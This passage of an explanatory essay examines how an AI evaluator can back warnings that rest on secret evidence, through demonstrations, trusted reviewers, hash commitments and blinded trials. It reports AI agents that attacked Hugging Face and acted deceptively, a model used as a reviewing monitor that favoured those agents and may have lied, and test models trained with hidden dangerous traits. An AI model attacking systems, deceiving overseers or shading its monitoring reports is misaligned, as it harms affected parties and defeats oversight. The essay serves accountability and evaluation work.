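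The objection to parallel construction is that defendants can't challenge evidence they don't know about. American courts often exclude evidence that police found by following up an illegal search. But a defendant who thinks the case began with a broken taillight, when it really began with a wiretap, has no reason to ask whether the wiretap was legal. If the case began with an informant, the defendant can't find out whether the informant was paid or had been wrong before. Parallel construction can also hide the original source from the judge, whereas a judge asked to accept a substitute for a classified document at least knows that the document exists.

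A developer has a similar interest in knowing how a demonstration was found. Suppose the nonprofit shows one alarming answer and says it came up in routine testing, when staff had actually tried 400 prompts on the one topic the secret test pointed to. The answer is still real, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model usually behaves. The nonprofit should therefore give the number of attempts and say that unpublished evidence guided the search.

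### Whether an evaluator may ever use a cover story

The case for a cover story is strongest when the nonprofit is protecting a person. Suppose an employee of the developer tells the nonprofit that an internal test found the model dangerous. The nonprofit normally explains how it found a danger, so if it refuses this time, the developer will suspect an informant and start looking for them. A short lie, such as "we found this with our own test," would protect the employee. The claim about the model would still be true, and people who believed the warning would be no worse off for being wrong about its origin. Most people think it is right to lie to someone who is hunting an innocent person, and the danger to the public strengthens the case.

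A developer may be able to tell that an evaluator has invented a test, because the test would be missing from the developer's records. The evaluator may never learn that its lie has failed. Britain told the Soviets that its reports on German plans came from senior German officers by way of Switzerland. Hinsley said that a Soviet agent at Bletchley was passing the decrypts to Moscow, so the Soviets must have known the truth for part of the war while the British kept telling the story.

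If the lie came out, it would weaken every later warning. If the regulator had seen a 10% chance that the nonprofit would warn regardless of its results, and exposure raised that to 50%, the probability of danger after a warning would fall from 24% to about 8%, too low to justify even a month's delay. Other evaluators would probably be trusted somewhat less too.

A cover story can also do harm while people still believe it. The Germans blamed radar and kept their ciphers, as Britain wanted, but the nonprofit needs the developer to repair the real fault. If it claimed that a clever prompt had exposed the danger, to hide a method that reads the model's internal activity, the developer might block that prompt, see the attack fail and release the model. A regulator might also rely on the false account in court. In the United States, knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency about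 something that matters to its decision can be a crime.

An evaluator should therefore not use cover stories, even to protect an informant. Consistent silence can provide most of the same protection. Bletchley Park often passed on decrypts as the opinion of an unnamed "source," and according to an account on the website Codes and Ciphers, shrewd readers could probably guess that codes were involved but could work out nothing more. The nonprofit could print the same sentence in every report: "We sometimes use confidential sources or unpublished methods to decide where to look, and we don't say when." The sentence won't expose an informant if the nonprofit starts printing it before it has one.

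Second evidence won't always protect the informant. If only three people saw the internal test, any warning that matches its result may lead the developer to them, however it is worded. The nonprofit should explain this risk to the informant before publishing anything, and take it into account when deciding what to publish.

### Building a demonstration

The nonprofit's secret test has shown that the model is good at the laboratory work that makes biological weapons hard to build. The nonprofit can now look for a way to show this with material it is willing to make public.

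To produce evidence it can show the public, the nonprofit could test whether the model helps people with a harmless task that needs the same skills as the dangerous one. Suppose it recruits 20 biology students and gives each a day to plan a difficult laboratory procedure. Ten use the model, and ten use only a search engine. Outside experts who don't know which students had the model grade the plans against a standard set in advance. If eight of the ten students with the model succeed and only two of the others do, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favor only about 1% of the time. The nonprofit can publish the task, the prompts and the plans, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the trial.

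Unlike GAO's chatbot tests, this trial has a comparison group, but it still wouldn't prove that the model can help with a weapon. A developer could argue that its model knows harmless microbes better than dangerous ones, or that its training removed the hazardous knowledge. The secret test addresses both objections, so the regulator should consider the two results together. The results aren't fully independent, because both depend on the nonprofit's view of which skills matter.

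The developer needs something closer to the real danger. The nonprofit can ask biologists who have never seen the 100 secret questions to write 20 new ones on the same broad subject. It then gives the developer the exact wording, the settings, the number of attempts and the marking rules so that the developer can run the questions itself. Training on these 20 would not directly expose the secret ones, although it might help the model with similar questions.

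Better still, the developer can write its own questions. People tend to believe results they produced themselves, and the nonprofit would reveal only the subject of the test. But the developer may test half-heartedly if it wants to release on schedule. The nonprofit should ask it to state in writing, before testing, what score would make it delay the release.

### When the demonstration gives away the method

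A demonstration can reveal the secret if it finds the fault in fewer tries than luck would probably require. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to only one in 10,000 ordinary prompts, and the nonprofit found the fault with a secret way of reading the model's internal activity. It publishes the fault and says that it tried 500 prompts. That many ordinary prompts would have only about a 5% chance of finding the fault by luck.

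The developer had thought there was a 20% chance that the nonprofit had such a method. If the method would find the fault 90% of the time, the developer should raise its estimate to about 82%.

A wide search would solve this, much as the reconnaissance flights did in the Mediterranean. If the nonprofit ran 20,000 ordinary prompts, it would have about an 86% chance of finding the fault without any secret method. The developer's estimate would then stay close to 20%. This is honest as long as the search is real, the nonprofit reports everything it finds, and it never says that the search came first. Wide searches are expensive, so this approach makes most sense for an evaluator that already runs them on every model.

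The student trial has a similar weakness. If the nonprofit chooses one unusual procedure, the developer can guess which technique the secret questions cover, and an attacker might learn which step is the hardest. Using five procedures from different parts of biology and publishing all the results would reveal much less, but the trial would need more students, because each procedure would otherwise have too few to show anything.

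### When no second evidence exists

Some dangers can't be shown safely. If a model can help someone make a weapon, and no harmless task would demonstrate the same ability, any convincing public demonstration would include instructions for making the weapon.

Other findings have no visible behavior to show. A secret method that reads a model's internal activity might suggest that the model is hiding an ability, even though the model fails every ordinary test of it. Until somebody gets the model to use that ability, the method's reading is the only evidence. It is still worth trying to produce a demonstration, but if the attempt fails, the nonprofit should say so, because the failure is some evidence that the method was wrong.

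Outsiders may also be unable to confirm an informant's report, because the developer holds the only record of its internal test. The nonprofit could ask a regulator with the necessary powers to request records of all the developer's safety tests from that period, because a request for one named test would point to the informant.

With three weeks until release, the nonprofit may also lose access to the model before it can recruit any students. It should issue the warning without waiting for the demonstration to be ready. It can say that a public trial is under way and promise to publish the result, whatever it is.

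## Having trusted reviewers check the secret evidence

If the nonprofit can't publish its test or find a good substitute, it can show the test to a few outsiders and let them say publicly whether the test supports the warning. Everyone else then has to trust these reviewers instead of the nonprofit. That helps only if the reviewers have less reason than the nonprofit to mislead people and know enough to recognize a bad test.

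### Setting up a review

The nonprofit's draft warnings say that two outside biologists have read its questions. A skeptical regulator will notice that the nonprofit picked them. The nonprofit may have picked friends, or asked several experts and named only those who agreed with it. The regulator could instead choose the reviewers from a list after the nonprofit and the developer each strike out a name or two.

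The reviewers should see the 100 questions, the prompts, the marking rules and the model's answers. They also need the results of every other test the nonprofit ran on the model, or they may unknowingly endorse a misleading selection of results. Before the reviewers read anything, they and the nonprofit should agree in writing on what the reviewers may publish. The agreement should let the nonprofit remove passages that would expose its questions, but not change or suppress the conclusion.

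Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how much such a review helps. Because the regulator saw a 10% chance that the nonprofit would warn regardless of its results, it put the probability of danger at 24% instead of 51%. Suppose a good reviewer endorses a warning only when the test flagged the model, while a bad reviewer endorses any warning.

| Chance that the reviewer is bad | Probability of danger after an endorsed warning |
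|---|---|
| 0% | 51% |
| 20% | 42% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 24% |

A perfect reviewer can restore belief to 51% at most, but a reviewer with a one-in-five chance of being useless still recovers about two thirds of the lost belief.

Most of that gain disappears if the nonprofit can consult several reviewers and report only favorable verdicts. If five reviewers each have a 20% chance of endorsing a baseless warning, there is a 67% chance that at least one will endorse it. A regulator who hears only about that endorsement should put the probability of danger at about 29%. The nonprofit should therefore announce the reviewers' names before they start, and promise that they will publish something whatever they find.

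### Intelligence for nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't using nuclear material for weapons. Its inspectors can visit sites but need to know where to look. National intelligence services are better at finding the first signs of a hidden site, but their accusations look partisan. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) argues that inspectors therefore need intelligence from governments, even though sharing it is controversial and carries risks for both sides.

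In 1992 North Korea told the agency that it had separated plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, only once. The agency's analysis of samples suggested that North Korea had done so several times. American satellite photographs then showed two places where North Korea might have hidden the resulting waste. In February 1993 Hans Blix, the agency's director, showed the photographs to its governing board in a closed meeting. The samples gave the board a reason for suspicion that didn't depend on trusting the Americans, and the board demanded access to both places. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

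The agency also rejects bad intelligence. Before the Iraq war, the United States gave it documents that appeared to show Iraq arranging to buy uranium from Niger. Inspectors soon found that they were forgeries, partly through errors that anyone could look up, such as a letter bearing the name of a foreign minister who had left office about a decade earlier. Mohamed ElBaradei, by then the director, reported this to the UN Security Council in March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, but the agency had no power over the decision to invade.

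With Iran, the agency had to assess a much larger collection. It reported in November 2011 that more than ten countries had supplied information about possible weapons work. It compared the technical content, the people named and the dates across these sources and with its own findings, and judged the information credible overall. Iran called documents in the collection forgeries. Some of the countries that supplied material had restricted what the agency could show Iran, and ElBaradei had complained that this made the allegations harder to discuss. In court, a judge can approve substitutes for secret documents, but the agency had no judge to decide whether Iran had seen enough to answer.

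#### Did better protection help?

Governments share little with an agency that leaks. Carnegie and Carson use the term "confidentiality system" for the rules and equipment that limit who can see sensitive material. They argue that an international body, which usually spreads information, should work as "a kind of bank vault" when the information is sensitive.

Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *Nuclear Proliferation*, tested this with new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and an analysis of every known case of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the agency got better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

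The link to sharing is easy to believe, since a government directly controls what it shares. The link to fewer facilities is harder to establish because other things also changed during the 1990s. The agency began sampling the environment for traces of nuclear work and gained wider rights of access, and the end of the Cold War changed many countries' reasons for wanting a bomb. Still, an AI review body that wants evaluators to share their secret tests should probably invest in security before asking for them.

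#### Who steers the inspectors?

Governments decide what to share, so they can send the agency evidence about their enemies and withhold evidence about their friends. Even if everything they send is true and the agency judges each case fairly, they will still direct its attention. Carnegie and Carson call this a subtle form of influence.

An evaluator could do the same by submitting for review its tests of one company's models but never its tests of models from a company that funds it. A reviewer who sees one file at a time can't detect this, but a standing body could if it asked each evaluator to list every model it had tested, with the results.

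### The Kaminsky flaw

In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky won over his critics by letting them review the details of a serious flaw he had kept secret. The flaw was in the domain name system, which translates names such as a bank's web address into the numbers that computers use. Kaminsky had worked privately with software makers for months, and they released fixes together on July 8. He asked other researchers not to speculate publicly about the details until his talk on August 6, so that network operators had time to install the fixes.

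The flaw affected the servers that look up addresses. A server sends out a question and accepts the first reply with the right identification number, one of 65,536. An attacker could send forged replies with guessed numbers, but after a failed attempt usually had to wait for the server to ask again, which might take a day. Kaminsky realized that an attacker could avoid the wait by asking the server about one made-up name after another at the same bank. Each name gave another chance to guess, and one correct guess could redirect the bank's whole domain. The fix made servers vary a second number too, which made guessing much harder without revealing what Kaminsky had discovered.

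Specialists had known for years that these identification numbers were weak, so some suspected that Kaminsky was promoting an old problem. Thomas Ptacek of the security firm Matasano was one of the doubters. Kaminsky explained the flaw by telephone to Ptacek and another researcher, Dino Dai Zovi. Both then said publicly that it was real and serious, and Ptacek told people to install the fix.

Their judgment was credible because they could assess the flaw themselves and had nothing to gain from backing down. For the same reasons, the nonprofit could invite the biologist who has criticized it most to review the evidence. This may not change the critic's mind, but a critic's endorsement would be more convincing than several from friends.

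The secret lasted 13 days. On July 21 the researcher Halvar Flake, whom Kaminsky had not briefed, published a nearly correct guess. Matasano then posted, apparently by accident, a full explanation it had prepared in advance. It quickly took the post down, but others had already copied it, and working attack code appeared within two days.

An outsider guessed the secret and a reviewer's firm confirmed it, but the 13 days before the leak were still useful. According to Kaminsky, 86% of the people who used his online checker in the first days had vulnerable servers, compared with 52% around the time of the leak, although people who use a checker are probably quicker than most to install fixes. The nonprofit should choose reviewers who will read the questions at its office and take no notes away, and it should still plan for a leak.

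### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which became public in late November 2026, is closer to a standing review body. According to GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026), it advises researchers on how to disclose an advance and whom to tell. Its 21 members serve in a personal capacity, so their universities and employers don't stand behind its statements. It can't make anyone publish a finding or replace software. Steve Weis, an Anthropic engineer, shared a link to the group and described it as independent of the company.

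The group's first case was a set of four lattice papers that Anthropic published on November 30. Much post-quantum encryption is based on lattice problems. One paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026). The attack would run on a quantum computer and solve certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, so the work would grow much more slowly with problem size than cryptographers had expected.

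In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026), the group concluded that the attack does not break the two main American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The group also expected the attack to improve and advised organizations to continue moving to post-quantum encryption.

A computer program had checked the proofs, so nobody had to rely on the group to know that the mathematics was right. The group judged what the mathematics meant for systems in use. Anthropic's own judgment on that would have been suspect, since an AI company might exaggerate a discovery to impress investors or play it down to avoid blame. Similarly, anyone with the files can confirm the nonprofit's score of 83, so the nonprofit needs reviewers mainly to judge whether that score indicates danger.

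The panel also made its reassurance easier to believe by predicting that the attack would improve, since a panel that only wanted to calm people would have left that out. Because Anthropic published the papers, other cryptographers could catch the panel's mistakes. Outsiders couldn't check the work of the nonprofit's reviewers this way, or that of anyone vouching for the undisclosed encryption discoveries that the US government warned about two days later.

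### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In AI, reviewers of secret evidence have mostly been evaluators examining a developer's secrets. In those reviews the accused company controls the evidence, while in the nonprofit's case the accuser does. Redaction rules matter in both cases.

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigate at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI added about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behavior. They excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's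 safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms. METR's private report had quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public report, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with special brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures and some background on how it had trained and used the main model. METR had the right to say whether the removals mattered. It stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

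The investigators had a good way to check whether OpenAI had given them a fair selection of records. They began with about 285 records of agents' work, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of a break-in. After they pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records, chosen by a simpler search. The investigators then took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They estimated that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the activity. The nonprofit's reviewers could make a similar check by picking random days from its computer logs and asking for the results of every test it ran on those days.

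Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI released a 37-page account on the same day as METR's 91 pages. METR had not seen OpenAI's account and had no mandate to confirm it, but a reader who saw the two together could easily assume METR had confirmed it. A reviewer's statement should therefore name the exact document it covers.

### Evaluators inside the companies

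By October 2026 this kind of access was becoming a standing arrangement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Anthropic explained that it wants to be accountable for its safety decisions but can't publish everything behind them, which is the same dilemma the nonprofit faces. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto its conclusions. The company can still require narrow redactions.

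OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the groups can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behavior. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months.

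The terms have varied a good deal, even for one evaluator.

| Review | What the company could do to the report | What the evaluator could still tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Refuse to approve it | That OpenAI had to approve it |
| METR on the Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | Remove any non-public information | The scope and terms, and whether the removals mattered |
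| METR on the speed of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Remove any non-public information | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| METR inside Anthropic, terms of October 2026 | Require narrow redactions, with no veto | Its conclusions about risk |
| Four groups inside OpenAI, terms of November 2026 | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay | In Apollo's case, the conditions and limits of its work |

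The June arrangement was the weakest. METR (2026) disclosed before presenting its findings that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. Readers can't know what OpenAI would have refused to approve, so they should give little weight to anything reassuring in the post.

#### When the company removes most of the evidence

A ban on vetoes doesn't guarantee that readers will see much of the evidence. From August to October 2026, METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. A table in the report lists the important evidence that they could and couldn't discuss.

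*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports the main finding, that most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a rate of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

Even so, METR told readers something they couldn't have learned otherwise. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. In a private version that METR could read, the company put its central estimate just below a factor of two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. Any reviewer who has both the private and sanitized versions of a report should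 publish this kind of comparison, because readers who see only the sanitized version can't make it themselves.

A committee of the British parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company couldn't share the full report or the missing information, which was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Anthropic's reason may well be sound, since METR's subject was how to build AI faster. But the committee can't check that, and a public body that can't see the evidence must rely on a single reviewer. The nonprofit can avoid this by letting the regulator's own staff read the questions too.

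#### Money

METR took no payment from OpenAI for its August investigation, in line with its usual policy. It accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, because three people had six days to read more than a thousand very long records, which they couldn't do without AI. OpenAI also raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute. Free credits don't enrich an evaluator, but the company that controls them can decide how thorough an investigation will be.

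Anthropic asks that its evaluators hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team uses Anthropic's offices and equipment, which makes the second condition hard to meet in full. The nonprofit's reviewers need only a few days and a locked room, so the regulator or a foundation with no stake in the dispute could pay them.

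### How a review can fail

#### Captured reviewers

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, and METR's staff are too close to the industry. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges writes that an accountant with such ties might have to give up the audit. Embedded evaluators also differ from the bank examiners to whom their supporters compare them, because a bank can't tell its examiner to leave.

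METR's own report supports part of this criticism. The investigators wrote that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though they stood by their main claims. On the forum LessWrong, some readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected that it couldn't be called independent when OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time. Others thought it was much better than having only OpenAI's account.

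Both views can be right, because the danger of capture depends on what the reviewer says. OpenAI had no reason to let METR falsely report that hundreds of the company's agents had joined an attack, so that report is credible despite OpenAI's control. A reassuring statement from the same investigators would deserve more suspicion.

The nonprofit faces the opposite suspicion, that its reviewers might endorse an alarming test too readily. Experts on biological weapons form a small community, and many of them worry about AI. A panel's doubts would therefore be more informative than its support. At least one reviewer should be someone who expected the warning to be wrong.

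#### Reviewers bound to silence

Anyone who sees secrets usually has to sign an agreement not to reveal them, and a badly drafted one can stop a reviewer from saying that the evidence is weak. Apollo Research obtained what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let it publicly describe the conditions and limitations of its work even where it can't describe what it saw (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

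Apollo soon used these rights. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models could act against users. Some researchers had already complained that the whole program fell far short of the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the program missed that commitment but still welcomed it, since nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything.

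The nonprofit can protect its reviewers' freedom to speak by setting a deadline and a short list of permitted conclusions. The reviewers might promise to announce by November 27 that the evidence supports the warning, that it doesn't, that they couldn't tell, or that they withdrew because of restrictions. None of these statements would reveal a test question, so the nonprofit has no good reason to block them. If the reviewers announce nothing by that date, readers should assume that someone stopped them.

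#### Reviewers who can't judge the method

METR's investigators had a harder task than Kaminsky's critics, who could understand the flaw in one telephone call because they worked on similar problems. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, though copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it often favored the agents, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. METR said it could not rule out that the model had lied.

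Biologists can judge the nonprofit's questions and mark the answers, but they couldn't evaluate a secret method for reading the model's internal activity, and perhaps nobody outside the nonprofit could. Reviewers who can't evaluate the method can still check that the nonprofit set its threshold in advance, kept complete records and reported them accurately. They should say they didn't judge whether the method works, because readers will otherwise assume they did.

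### A reviewer's statement

Suppose the regulator has chosen three reviewers for the nonprofit's test, two biologists and a statistician. Their public statement might read:

> We reviewed the evidence for the nonprofit's public warning about this model. The regulator chose us and paid for our time. None of us has worked for the nonprofit or the developer, and one of us had publicly criticized the nonprofit's earlier tests. We read all 100 questions, the prompts, the marking rules and the model's answers. The two biologists among us marked the answers again without seeing the original marks, and gave the model 82 instead of 83. The nonprofit's dated records show that it set the threshold of 70 before the test. We checked five randomly chosen days of its computer logs and found no unreported tests of this model. We did not run the model ourselves or test the developer's safety filters. We agree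 that the warning reports the test accurately, but disagree about what the result means. Two of us think there is about a 50% chance that the model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. The third puts it at about 20%, because the questions barely cover a practical step at which many skilled people fail. All three of us would support a one-month delay to test the filters. The nonprofit removed a sentence describing that step from this statement, but the removal does not affect our conclusions. The nonprofit could not change them or stop us from publishing them.

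The statement separates what the reviewers checked from what they concluded, so a reader who distrusts their judgment about the danger can still accept that the score is real. It also gives both probabilities, because an average of 40% would hide the disagreement and "most of us support the warning" would hide the reason for it. The public version of the Iraq estimate made this mistake by leaving out which agencies disagreed.

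The dissenter's reason is vague because a precise one would tell an attacker which step is hard. The regulator can hear the precise reason in private and ask another biologist about it. The three reviewers' agreement on the delay is probably the most useful information for an official with a week to decide, since the 20% and 50% estimates are both above the 10% at which a month's delay is worthwhile.

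## Proving that a secret method works

An evaluator can prove some things about a secret method without showing it to anyone, even when no reviewer can judge the method. It can publish a commitment to prove when it reached a conclusion, and enter a blinded trial to measure how often its conclusions are right.

### How a commitment works

A commitment relies on a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short code called a hash. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to work back from the hash to the file, or to make two files with the same hash. The nonprofit would use it in four steps:

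1. It writes its finding in a file.
2. It adds a line of random characters to the file.
3. It computes the hash and publishes it somewhere that other people keep dated copies.
4. Later, it publishes the whole file, and anyone can compute the hash again and compare.

The random line prevents the developer from guessing the file's contents. If the file contained only the sentence "The model scored 83 out of 100," the developer could hash that sentence with every score from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. With 32 random characters added, there are far too many possibilities to try.

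If the hashes match, the nonprofit had exactly this file when it published the hash. The file may still be wrong, since anyone can hash a false statement.

The nonprofit should also publish the hash before the developer gives it access to the model. Suppose it wants to prove that it set the danger threshold at 70 before the test. If it publishes the hash the day before the official test, when it already has access, a skeptic can reply that it had secretly run the test, seen a score of 83 and then chosen a lower threshold.

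Because the nonprofit can never publish its hazardous questions, it can open this commitment only to the reviewers, who can compute the hash themselves and say publicly that it matches. Their confirmation is stronger evidence than the nonprofit's own dated records, which it could have altered. If the nonprofit hashes each question separately with its own random line, it can also publish the harmless questions later and keep the others secret.

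### Committing to every possible answer

Commitments make one kind of fraud easy. Suppose an evaluator with no useful method wants to look as if it can predict which of five new models are dangerous. There are 32 possible combinations of "dangerous" and "harmless," so it writes each one in a separate file and publishes a hash of each file in a different place. Once it is known which models are dangerous, the evaluator reveals the one file with all five correct answers and never mentions the other 31.

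To prevent itself from opening only the hashes of correct predictions, an evaluator should announce in advance the one place where it will post hashes, number them, and give a date by which it will open them all. Readers should ignore hashes posted anywhere else and count any still unopened after that date as wrong. For a single set of predictions, it's simpler to hash one file containing all of them, since the evaluator then has to open the whole file.

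The trick works best with yes-or-no predictions, because there are few possible answers. It works badly with detailed findings such as software flaws, because nobody could write down every possible flaw and hope that one turned out to exist.

### The hashes for Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic used commitments to back up a claim it could not yet prove. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the company's new model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. They described a few repaired flaws in full and published 15 hashes for reports and attack programs that they kept secret, including two attacks on web browsers and a way past a phone's lock screen.

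Anthropic promised to replace each hash with the document behind it within 135 days of telling the software's maker about the flaw. It conceded in a footnote to the post that the hashes prove nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty."

All 15 hashes were still in place on July 17, 101 days after the post and within the 135-day limit, although one covered a flaw that had become public on the day Anthropic published it.

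#### The ledger

Anthropic has since applied the idea on a much larger scale. It opened a public dashboard on May 22, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026). The dashboard includes a ledger of hashes, one for each flaw that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. On November 2, according to Anthropic (2026), the ledger had 7,349 entries. The company had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers and knew of 629 that they had fixed.

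Anthropic gives no total for the findings it has revealed. The nearest figure is the number of entries the ledger marks as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) put that number at 217 of 7,349, or about 3%, up from 27 in June and 202 in September. VulnCheck also describes all the entries as "made public," which is misleading because most still show little more than a hash, a date and a severity rating.

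Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whereas the 217 is based only on the ledger's status labels. Some of the difference is probably deliberate, since Anthropic's policy is generally to wait 45 days after a fix before publishing full details. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and ends its article with an advertisement for its products.

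The ledger defends well against selective opening. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) states that hashes are never removed and that withdrawn and duplicate entries stay on the list with a label. VulnCheck counted 419 withdrawn entries and more than 1,650 duplicates. But if Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, readers see only the hash and a date, so they can't tell an honest correction from an embarrassing mistake.

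Anthropic does not list random text among the contents of each hashed document. The omission probably matters little, because each document includes a long technical description that an outsider would have to guess word for word. The nonprofit's questions are short and easier to guess, so they would need the random line.

#### Whose dates?

The ledger's dates are its main weakness. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and says that this date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan* (2026), the entry for a flaw in the encryption library Botan, lists March 28 as the commitment date and April 6 as the date of the fix. But the ledger did not open until May 22, so it can't prove to an outsider that Anthropic found the flaw before the fix. The Botan developers are better witnesses because, according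 to the entry, they acknowledged Anthropic's report on March 27.

Another entry doesn't support the claim even if Anthropic's dates are accurate. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-45SRWS4Q · bearssl* (2026) gives May 28 as the commitment date for a flaw that the developers had fixed on April 6. By May 28, anyone could have worked out the flaw from the fix.

The dates of disclosure are also unreliable. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the ledger's reveal dates did not match the days when findings appeared, because Anthropic had updated the ledger only in occasional large batches. Garrity also noted, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, that by June ten findings had passed the company's 90-day limit without being opened. The 15 hashes in the April post are better evidence of timing, since thousands of people could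 read and copy them that day.

Even a well-dated hash would not show whether the findings are correct. Anthropic pays outside security firms to check that, and they judged 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed to be real. But according to VulnCheck, the developers of the download tool curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service as not being security flaws, and confirmed only six, all of low severity.

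The nonprofit could avoid the dating problem by emailing each hash to the regulator and posting it on a public mailing list the same day.

### How a blinded trial works

To show that its method gives correct answers, the evaluator needs test models for which someone else knows the right answer. An independent organizer, such as a government testing body, takes 20 copies of a model and tosses a coin for each. On heads, the organizer trains a hidden dangerous trait into the copy. On tails, it gives the copy the same amount of training on something harmless, so that the evaluator can't just look for signs of recent training. The organizer numbers the models at random, writes down which are dangerous, and publishes a hash of that answer key.

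The evaluator then examines the models in private and sends back 20 labels, each "dangerous" or "clean." The organizer opens the key and counts the correct labels, which shows how well the method works without revealing what it is.

An evaluator that guessed would have an even chance of being right about each model. Of the 1,048,576 possible patterns of right and wrong answers, 6,196 have 16 or more right, so guessing would produce a score of 16 or more about 0.6% of the time. A score of 14 or more is much less impressive, because guessing would produce it about 6% of the time.

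The coin tosses make it harder to score well by guessing. If the evaluator knew that exactly ten models were dangerous and randomly chose ten to label as dangerous, its chance of getting at least 16 right would be about 1.2%, twice as high as with the coin tosses.

The evaluator should also commit to a hash of its software before the trial. Otherwise it could use a slow and careful method on the 20 models and a careless one for its real warnings. A reviewer can later confirm that the software behind a warning has the same hash.

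### How many models a trial needs

The organizer should report hits and false alarms separately, because two evaluators can get the same number of labels right even though their warnings are not equally reliable. Suppose the coin tosses produced ten dangerous models and ten clean ones. One evaluator flags all ten dangerous models and four clean ones. Another flags six dangerous models and no clean ones. Both label 16 models correctly, but the first has a false-alarm rate of 40%, so its warning would raise a 5% suspicion that a model is dangerous to only about 12%.

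Even a perfect record on ten clean models proves little. If the true false-alarm rate were 26%, the evaluator would have about a 5% chance of that result, so the trial shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 26%. Showing that it is below 4%, the nonprofit's estimate for its own test, takes 74 clean models with no false alarms, or 117 with one.

| Clean models, with no false alarms | The false-alarm rate is probably below | Chance that a method with a true rate of 1% does this well |
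|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 20 | 14% | 82% |
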